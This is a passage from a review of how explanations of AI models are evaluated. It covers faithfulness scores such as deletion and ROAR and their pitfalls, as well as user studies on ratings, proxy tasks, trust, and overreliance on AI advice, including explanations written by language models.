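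Another kind of test compares the explanation with what people marked as important. For text, researchers measure the overlap between the model's highlights and a human annotator's. For images, they often use the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point of the heat map falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. DeYoung and colleagues call this agreement plausibility and stress that a plausible explanation need not be faithful.

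Their results on film reviews compare LIME with attention weights, which a network assigns to words as it processes a text. Attention agreed better with the human highlights, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280, where random words scored 0.259. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129, with random words at 0.058. Human agreement alone would therefore make LIME look barely better than chance, although it was the better guide to what changed the model's answer.

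### Retraining after removal

A model may fail on a photograph with half its pixels missing because the picture is unlike anything in its training data, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this problem on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their classifier was right 76.68% of the time on intact photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new model trained on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%, so the damaged photographs still contained most of the information.

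Hooker and colleagues' test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), takes account of this. The researcher computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, trains a new model from scratch on the damaged images and measures its accuracy. The more the accuracy falls, the better the map was at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting to average out chance differences. The basic methods they tested did no better than choosing pixels at random, and only some methods that combine many noisy versions of a map did clearly better.

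ROAR takes computing time, and it measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the model that the map was supposed to explain. The new model can learn from clues that the old one ignored. If two regions of an image carry the same information, removing one may not lower accuracy at all, even if the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues discuss this redundancy problem and recommend testing at several levels of removal.

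Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can get a better ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. Their proof uses an image with two pixels, each randomly on or off, where the correct label is the value of the first pixel. The original map gives the top rank to whichever pixel the model treats as important, which is sometimes the second. They then process the map so that the first pixel always ranks highest. The new map is the same whatever the model does, so it contains no information about the model. But removing the top-ranked pixel now always removes the one that determines the label, so the ROAR score improves.

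When Song and colleagues blurred existing heat maps for real images, the average ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring cannot add information about the model. On ROAD, a later variant meant to fix some of ROAR's problems, it improved in 78 of 81. This is probably because blurring turns scattered pixels into solid patches, and removing patches lowers accuracy more. In photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained model with 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Some of the differences between blurred and original maps were small, but their direction was consistent enough that a better ROAR score is only weak evidence of a more faithful map.

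### Benchmark suites

Benchmark suites package several scores with datasets and models so that researchers can compare explanation methods under the same conditions. ERASER does this for text, with seven datasets ranging from film reviews to clinical trial reports. M4, from 2023, covers feature attributions across several kinds of data and model. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports that M4 showed common faithfulness scores to correlate only weakly with one another and that they can give contradictory rankings of the same methods.

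*DocXEval* (2026), a newer test suite, found more agreement between scores. It evaluates explanations for models that interpret documents from both their text and their appearance. Five of its faithfulness scores, including sufficiency and a version of deletion, ranked explanation methods in much the same order, while two others correlated with none of the rest. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because all five scores depend on altering inputs and may share the same biases. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanations for image models, still presents the older deletion, insertion and pointing game tests as standard measures, and adds that many studies simply compare maps with images by eye.

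Two of ERASER's datasets contain explanations that people wrote in their own words, but DeYoung and colleagues left these out and kept only the highlights. A language model's written explanation needs a different kind of test because it doesn't rank the inputs, so a tester can't remove them in order. The tester can instead change a fact in the question and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. If a model's loan recommendation changes with the applicant's gender and its written reasons never mention gender, the reasons are incomplete. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because testers can only try changes they have thought of.

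### Whether better scores mean more useful explanations

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 laypeople judge whether an image classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw three similar photographs from the training data. One type of heat map was a control that highlighted the most eye-catching object in the photograph without using the classifier. The photographs came from ImageNet or from a collection of dog breeds, and the researchers had altered a third of them to fool the classifier.

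| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | Users' accuracy, ImageNet | Users' accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM builds its map from a network's last image-processing layer, and Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best support the model's answer. Neither helped much on this deliberately difficult mix. Results were better when the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On ImageNet, the classifier alone was right about 81% of the time, people who saw its confidence about 85%, and people who also saw a heat map up to 89%. With dog breeds, people who had heat maps did worse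 than the classifier alone.

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether users did better with heat maps that matched human-drawn boxes around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the other combinations of method and dataset gave correlations between −0.12 and 0.07. The box-matching scores measure agreement with annotators, and the study did not test deletion, although it is sometimes cited against computed scores in general. It calculated the correlations only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so they show whether well-placed maps lead people to accept right answers, not whether the maps help people catch wrong ones.

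Colin and colleagues did test deletion. They recruited 1,150 people and measured how well they learned to predict a model's answers, which is a proxy task. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, either with heat maps or without, and then predicted its answers for seven new images. They did this three times. No heat maps appeared during the predictions, so participants could not read the answer off the explanation and had to have learned something about the model. The measure of success was

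Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

where f(x) is the model's answer, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied K images with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a person who has studied the same images without them. The overall Utility combines the results after 5, 10 and 15 images. A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

The first dataset showed huskies and wolves, which the model told apart by the background, such as snow or grass. Participants' accuracy in the three rounds was 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% with Grad-CAM, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% without explanations, which gives Grad-CAM a Utility of 1.34. The second dataset showed leaves from two plant families that laypeople could not easily tell apart by shape, and Grad-CAM scored 1.10. The third used ImageNet images of two kinds of fox, half of which the model misclassified,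 and Grad-CAM scored 0.90. None of the six methods differed significantly from no explanation on the foxes, so the score of 0.90 isn't good evidence of harm.

A plausible reason for the contrast is that heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. A map that highlights the snow behind a wolf is enough for a viewer to learn that the model relies on snow, but one that highlights a fox's ears leaves the viewer to guess whether their shape, size or colour mattered. Colin and colleagues found some support for this, because heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. In the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel, one of the researchers, takes this as a reason to work on explanations that name the concepts a model uses.

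Deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relation to Utility, and some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful for huskies and leaves. But only six methods were tested per dataset, so faithfulness could still help a little despite the slightly negative trend.

The percentages are out of date because both experiments used image networks designed in the mid-2010s, and today's models are much more accurate and can produce explanations in words. Heat maps have not done well in other studies of that period either. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, concludes that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed them, although its evidence includes these two experiments.

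### Newer tests of the same question

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared LIME, Grad-CAM and a third heat-map method in a study with 166 people. The best method depended on whether they judged the maps by participants' ratings, participants' performance or computed scores. The maps differed in appearance as well as in faithfulness, as in the work of Colin and colleagues, so it is hard to say which difference affected people.

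Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied faithfulness and held everything else constant. Their 200 participants saw irregular curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. There was no real AI, so the researchers knew which stretch mattered and could make the explanation's highlighting overlap with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without feedback but with the highlighting still visible. Average accuracy at the four levels was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

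So faithfulness can matter a good deal to users, which is a reason not to read too much into the missing correlation with deletion scores. However, the effect was not proportional to the overlap, because participants were already close to guessing at 70% and could do little worse below that. The effect of dropping from 100% to 85% remains uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues think that competing explanation methods could plausibly differ by about 15 points of overlap, so researchers may be ranking methods by differences whose effect on users is unknown. Even with perfect highlighting, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers, and many of the others stayed near chance.

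For counterfactual explanations, researchers compute other scores, such as how many features change and how far the altered case lies from the original. Liedeker and colleagues had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, then compared the ratings with seven computed scores. Across all 85, one score correlated with overall ratings at 0.31 and the other six at less than 0.1. Some correlations changed direction between topics. For example, a score for how unrelated the changed features were to one another correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per topic, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations within each. It also measured people's opinions of the explanations, not whether the explanations helped them make decisions.

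### Faithfulness in audits

Explanations aren't only for end users. An auditor checking a model for hidden flaws needs to know what the model relies on, even if that information doesn't help a layperson. Petsiuk and colleagues argue for keeping people out of the score for this reason. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, a map that highlights the grass is correct, even though an annotator would have drawn a box around the cow. On this view, a faithfulness score can still have value when it correlates poorly with usefulness, because it was never meant to measure usefulness.

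The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports this argument in one respect. On ImageNet, people did about as well with the heat map that ignored the classifier as with Grad-CAM, so users' accuracy alone could not show that one of the maps contained no information about the model. A computed test can distinguish them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomise a model and check whether its heat maps change. Some published methods produced maps that did not depend on the model, so even convincing maps from these methods are unsuitable for finding its faults.

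But this argument supports faithfulness more than the scores researchers use to measure it. An auditor can't put much trust in a deletion score that depends on the replacement value, or in a ROAR score that improves when someone blurs the map. Auditors also have to understand the explanations. The husky experiment was close to an audit, since participants could do well only by discovering that the model relied on the background. Heat maps helped them discover this, but the deletion scores didn't predict well which heat maps would help most.

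## Ratings and proxy tasks

Researchers who test an explanation on people often ask what they think of it or give them a proxy task, which stands in for the real decision. Both methods are cheaper than studying real decisions, but they usually don't track how the explanation affects people over time.

### How few papers involve people

Suh and colleagues' finding that only 0.7% of explainability papers report a human study depends on how they searched. They searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for English-language papers with a phrase such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract, excluding reviews and workshop papers. To find human studies, they required a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". This left 253 papers. They set aside 16 as off topic, and three people scored each of the other 237, of which 109 reported no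 study with people.

The search terms did not include "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". The true share is therefore probably well above 0.7%. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, of which only about one in five included an evaluation with users.

The human studies were also often weak. Of the 128 papers with a human study, 13 did not report the number of participants. Many studies used little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the method seemed explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse alternative.

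### A proxy task and a real decision

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested the same two types of explanation with a proxy task and with a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The researchers made the AI wrong a quarter of the time. One type of explanation showed four meals the AI considered similar, leaving people to work out what the meals had in common. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

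In the proxy task, participants saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed data from 183. In the decision task, participants judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The researchers recruited 113 people for this task and analysed data from 102. Of these, 65 saw both types of explanation in turn, 19 saw advice without explanations and 18 had no AI.

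| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: AI's answers predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision task: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

After the proxy task, 62% of participants said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals if they had to judge fat content. After the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though people caught more of the AI's errors with the similar meals. Because the questions had only two answers, missing an error meant accepting the wrong advice, which participants did 37% of the time with similar meals and 52% with ingredient lists.

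The two types of explanation tied on the proxy task, so its score did not rank them wrongly. Overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly either. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the figures in the table give an accuracy of about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredient lists. The difference appeared only when the researchers separated right advice from wrong. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

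They think the two tasks demand different amounts of attention. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, whereas someone deciding about a meal can skip it and accept the advice. A follow-up in which eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud fits this account. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each case may have made them look harder at the explanations. If so, thinking aloud, a standard technique for studying how people use software, changes the behaviour it is meant to reveal.

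The same caution applies to the prediction task of Colin and colleagues, in which heat maps helped people discover that a model recognised wolves by the snow. The task showed what people can learn from a heat map when learning about the model is their only job, which may be more than a radiologist would learn while working through forty scans.

### Satisfaction with empty explanations

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but gives the user no new information. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. If users are as happy with placebic explanations as with useful ones, a developer cannot tell from a satisfaction survey which kind the system produces.

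In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested this with 189 people. Participants chose the age at which invented people should claim their US Social Security pensions to get the most money over their lifetimes. They practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each. A third of them got no explanation of the answer, a third got a placebic one, and a third got an "actionable" one, meaning one with usable content. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 pays the most in the long run. The actionable one was that people with long lives should claim later because waiting raises the monthly payment. Everyone then did ten more scenarios without explanations.

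In this test, participants' choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between actionable explanations and none was not. The actionable group still earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent for both kinds of explanation, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

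That rating was perhaps unlikely to track performance, because two of its three statements were about enjoying the agent or working with it. Other ratings tracked performance better. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.39), as did those who found the explanations helpful (−0.32). But they gave these ratings after a test that showed them their errors and bonuses as they went, so they may have been judging the practice by their scores.

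An earlier experiment with chess puzzles, in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), had a similar result. Some participants learned that a recommended move attacked the king and rook at once, while others learned only that it was the most advantageous move. The first group did better on later puzzles without help, but the groups' ratings did not differ significantly. About 30 people per group answered the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in ratings.

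Shymanski and colleagues expected placebic explanations to please people more than no explanation, but neither experiment showed this. Results elsewhere vary. In the meal experiment, explanations raised trust in the AI from 3.17 to 3.56. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) compares explanations written by a language model with explanations borrowed from a different case. Accuracy was 47.9% with the real explanations, 45.8% with the borrowed ones and 45.0% with neither, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Confidence was still higher with the real explanations than with none, but it did not differ significantly between real and borrowed ones.

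Useful explanations can also get low ratings. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), counterfactual explanations improved people's performance but got the lowest satisfaction scores, and rule-based explanations got the highest.

Some evidence supports using ratings. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes experiments in which people had to find their way with incomplete information. A computer model sorted explanations into good, medium and bad. People's helpfulness ratings followed the same order, and better explanations led to shorter routes. Ratings may work better when people can easily picture how they would use the explanation, as they can with route advice. It is much harder to judge whether a pension rule will carry over to the next case.

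### Reported trust and observed reliance

Trust questionnaires are supposed to reflect behaviour more closely than satisfaction surveys do. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people for *Not All Trust is the Same* and analysed data from 298 of them. Participants imagined working in a university's support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave advice, which was wrong in four cases. Half of the participants saw the advice immediately, and the others saw it only after giving their own answer. About half of each group also saw the three features of the student's record that best supported the AI's prediction. Participants didn't learn which answers were right until the end.

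Participants' trust scores correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often they agreed with the AI, accounting for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Among participants who answered first, trust correlated just as weakly with how often they switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it.

The true correlation may be stronger than 0.25, because 15 yes-or-no decisions give only a rough measure of a person's tendency to rely on advice. If every participant had the same 73% probability of agreeing in each case, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in their agreement rates. The actual figure was 12.5. A questionnaire can't correlate strongly with a measure this noisy, so a longer series of decisions would give a fairer test.

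The comparison between the two procedures is harder to dismiss. Participants who had to answer first accepted wrong advice significantly more often, with odds about 1.6 times as high. Earlier experiments on cognitive forcing (making people think before they accept advice) had led researchers to expect the opposite. The procedure had no significant overall effect on reported trust. With explanations, trust was higher among people who answered first (3.34 against 3.09 on a five-point scale), and without them it was about the same (3.20 against 3.25). A developer who compared the procedures by questionnaire alone would have missed the rise in overreliance, and might have seen the higher trust among people with explanations as a reason to ask for an answer first.

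The stakes were imaginary, and the AI's errors followed no pattern that an explanation could have revealed, so the direction of the effect may differ in other settings.

### A more careful questionnaire

Many studies use questions written for that study alone, and bad questions could explain some of the mismatch between ratings and behaviour. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a scale for measuring whether users feel able to predict what a system will do. They cut 60 candidate statements to six after expert reviews, interviews with crowdworkers and a trial with 200 people. Users rate statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" from 1 to 7. The statements cover whether the user has seen enough of the system's behaviour, whether that behaviour is consistent, and whether the user feels able to predict it overall.

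The trial used an invented system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Ratings differed between its more and less predictable versions, as they should. Schuff and colleagues then gave another 200 people a working program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive. Participants studied 20 examples, predicted the program's answers for new sentences and filled in the scale. Some saw explanations as heat maps, others saw the same information as bar charts, and others saw no explanations. For some of this last group, the researchers added random noise to the program.

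Heat maps led to higher ratings than bar charts, but not to better predictions. Noise made people's predictions worse but left the ratings unchanged. The simple correlation between ratings and correct predictions was 0.05, effectively zero. Ratings were positively related to correct predictions only in a statistical model that also included trust and several other factors. In that model, people who trusted the program more were worse at predicting it.

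Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants mistook their own sense of whether a review was positive for knowledge of the program. Participants had no similar intuition about the coloured shapes. This would be a problem for using the scale with professionals such as doctors and loan officers, who also have strong opinions about the right answer. The researchers argue that the feeling of predictability is worth measuring in its own right, much as it is useful to know that students in active classes can learn more while feeling that they learn less. They do not offer the scale as a replacement for testing predictions, or claim that their results would hold over longer use.

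### What a single rating can and cannot show

Ratings are direct evidence of how people react to an explanation. They can show that people find the wording confusing, that a chart takes too much effort or that they would rather not use the system. These reactions matter because an explanation can't help people who ignore it. Spillner and colleagues recommend measuring users' perceptions whenever acceptance of the system is a goal. For comprehension, a short test is safer than asking people whether they understood. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test.

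A single rating cannot show whether a user is forming a habit of deference, because the habit is a change in behaviour. Suppose two doctors each give a heat map six points out of seven after a month. One still reads every X-ray before looking at the map, but the other has stopped and may not have noticed the change. Monthly ratings would show whether their opinions had shifted. To detect the habit, researchers would have to record, early and late in the period, how often each doctor accepts wrong advice or how long each looks at the image. Such records are scarce even in research on reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ratings alongside behavioural measures in 20 of their 22 experiments, but they report that studies rarely measure whether users lose skills.

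The best argument for ratings is that they are cheap enough to use early. A developer with ten designs can show them to a few dozen people in an afternoon and drop any that nobody can read, before paying for a study of decisions. This works as long as designs need only a low rating to pass. If the developer kept only the best-liked design, the counterfactuals that helped people most in the 2025 experiment could be among the first dropped.

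## Single-session experiments on decisions

The most direct way to test whether an explanation improves decisions is to have people make the decisions with and without it. In the standard experiment, participants practise a task and then work through a few dozen cases in one sitting. Researchers randomly assign them to see either the AI's advice alone or the advice with an explanation, and some add a group that works without the AI. They choose the cases so that the AI is wrong on a fixed share, often between 15% and 40%. They score participants' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, to see whether an explanation helps people judge the advice or just makes them more likely to accept it.

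### Explanations that raised acceptance

Early experiments often used an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Any explanation that made people follow this AI more often would raise their accuracy, even if it didn't help them spot the AI's errors.

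Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each condition passed a screening test and finished. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted text supporting either the AI's answer or both possible answers. For LSAT questions, it was a short written argument. Participants learned the right answer after each case. On the reviews, they could earn an extra bonus only by beating the AI.

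On beer reviews, people working without the AI were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted support for that answer. Explanations gave no significant advantage on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

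Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were obvious to people, who may have learned to discount its advice. One participant reported following the AI for a few rounds, then stopping after it gave two wrong answers.

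The researchers also tried highlighting support for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, but overall accuracy didn't improve. One reason may be that the AI was still usually right in those cases. In each set of reviews, it was right in 18 of the 25 cases where it was least confident, so people who doubted it indiscriminately would have lost more right answers than they gained.

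### Pooled results

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Later papers don't always count the experiments the same way. The researchers calculated 370 effect sizes and expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

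People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In one experiment they cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same experiment, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%.

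Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations and more into studying how people and AI divide the work. That seems too strong, because their analysis compares experiments that differ in many other ways and uses overall performance, which can hide opposite effects on right and wrong advice. An average near zero would fit both explanations that do nothing and the results for beer reviews.

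Another possibility is that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical experiment had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. People given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = −0.31). Those given both tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the 95% interval is −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate is based on 24 effect sizes.

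None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain this. The estimate also doesn't isolate what explanations contribute. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who had feedback and explanations did better than either the AI or people working alone, but so did people who had feedback without explanations.

Newer work seems somewhat more favorable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI gained more over people alone in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002). The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Gains over people alone are also a weak test of an explanation when the AI outperforms people. In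 the experiments that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide how much effort to spend on checking advice, and that most earlier explanations did not make checking easier. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Having four exits made overreliance easier to measure, because a person guessing at random would match wrong advice only a quarter of the time, compared with half for two exits.

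The main explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares to a side. In the small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong advice about as often with the highlighted path as without it. In the large mazes, where solving the maze without the AI took much more effort, the path clearly reduced this overreliance and raised accuracy.

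The other studies varied the effort of checking the AI's advice and the reward for a right answer. When the explanation was a written list of directions (such as "left, up, right"), people accepted wrong advice more often than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after illegally crossing a wall, nobody accepted wrong advice, although only 15 people saw this version. Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

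A simplified formula makes the account more precise. Suppose a right answer is worth B, the AI is right with probability p, and checking costs effort worth c but always leads to the right answer. Accepting the advice unchecked is worth pB on average, and checking is worth B − c, so checking pays when

c < (1 − p)B

With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer, checking is worthwhile if the effort it takes, c, is worth at most 10 cents to the user. With a 1-cent bonus, the limit is 0.2 cents. A good explanation lowers c, but this matters only if it moves c from above the limit to below it.

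This could explain why explanations often make no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews used by Bansal and colleagues were too easy for explanations to save much effort, while the arguments about LSAT questions took too much effort to check. They also say that, for meals, adding up the fat or calories in a list of ingredients is about as hard as guessing from the photograph.

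Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made overreliance worse. A failure to save effort would not explain this, since it should leave reliance unchanged. The formula suggests a reason, because the p that matters is the user's own estimate. An explanation that makes the AI seem more reliable raises this estimate, so checking looks less worthwhile even if c stays the same. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their results by calling the AI's answers "suggestions", avoiding human terms for the AI and giving no feedback during the main trials. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the AI had a name, Marvin, and displayed its confidence. The two sets of results are compatible if explanations usually both make checking easier and make the AI seem more reliable, and which effect is larger depends on the design.

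The maze studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but they probably provide little evidence of how often real ones do. A path through a maze is close to a proof, because users can check whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. When a heat map highlights the right part of the lung on an X-ray, a doctor still has to work out whether the diagnosis is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many feature attributions don't show users whether an answer is true, and that they designed their own explanations to be perfect.

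### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain almost any answer in fluent prose, but whether the explanation helps people check the answer seems to depend on the task. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first had 27 students solve visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid with one panel missing. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, either a written rationale or a heat map. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

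The researchers then compared separate groups of 20 students on visual puzzles and on LSAT questions. The AI was right in 60% of cases. Students recovered from an AI error only if they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one.

| Task and support added to the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Recovered from wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
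| Visual puzzles: AI's probability for each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: AI's probability for each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The result for visual puzzles is weaker evidence against fluent explanations than it looks, because each recovery rate comes from only 80 decisions, the difference across conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the conditions used different AI models. An early version of the paper claimed significantly better recovery with probabilities, but the revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, treats the difference as descriptive only.

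On LSAT questions, the language model's explanations did best on every measure. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem, whereas when a visual pattern is described in writing, readers have to translate the description back into shapes. Similarly, in the maze studies, written directions were less useful than a highlighted path. Probabilities may have done poorly on the LSAT because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

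These LSAT results are harder to reconcile with those of Bansal and colleagues, whose explanations made people worse at catching errors on the same kind of question. In that experiment, one of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for each wrong answer. A language model's argument for its own wrong answer may have a visible gap, which would make the mistake easier to catch. Neither experiment tested this, but if it is true, the advantage could shrink as models produce better arguments for wrong answers.

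*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports results closer to the earlier pattern. Explanations raised reliance on the AI, but much of the increase came from cases where its prediction was wrong, so accuracy barely changed. This breakdown was also exploratory. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12% in a question-answering task.

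### Evidence and conversation

A system can show people the evidence and let them check it for themselves instead of explaining its answer. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty. Some participants also saw reasons for the verdict, others saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could click to open two source documents. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or call for more research.

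Participants most often named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whichever explanation they saw. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but turned to them when the explanation seemed weak. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the same experiment, participants' confidence and self-reported reliance did not differ between types of explanation.

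Because everyone had access to the documents, the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. They were probably also popular partly because they were convenient. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people followed links to outside sources only 22–28% of the time. If written explanations lead people to skip evidence that is one click away, they may lead people to skip evidence even more often when it is harder to find.

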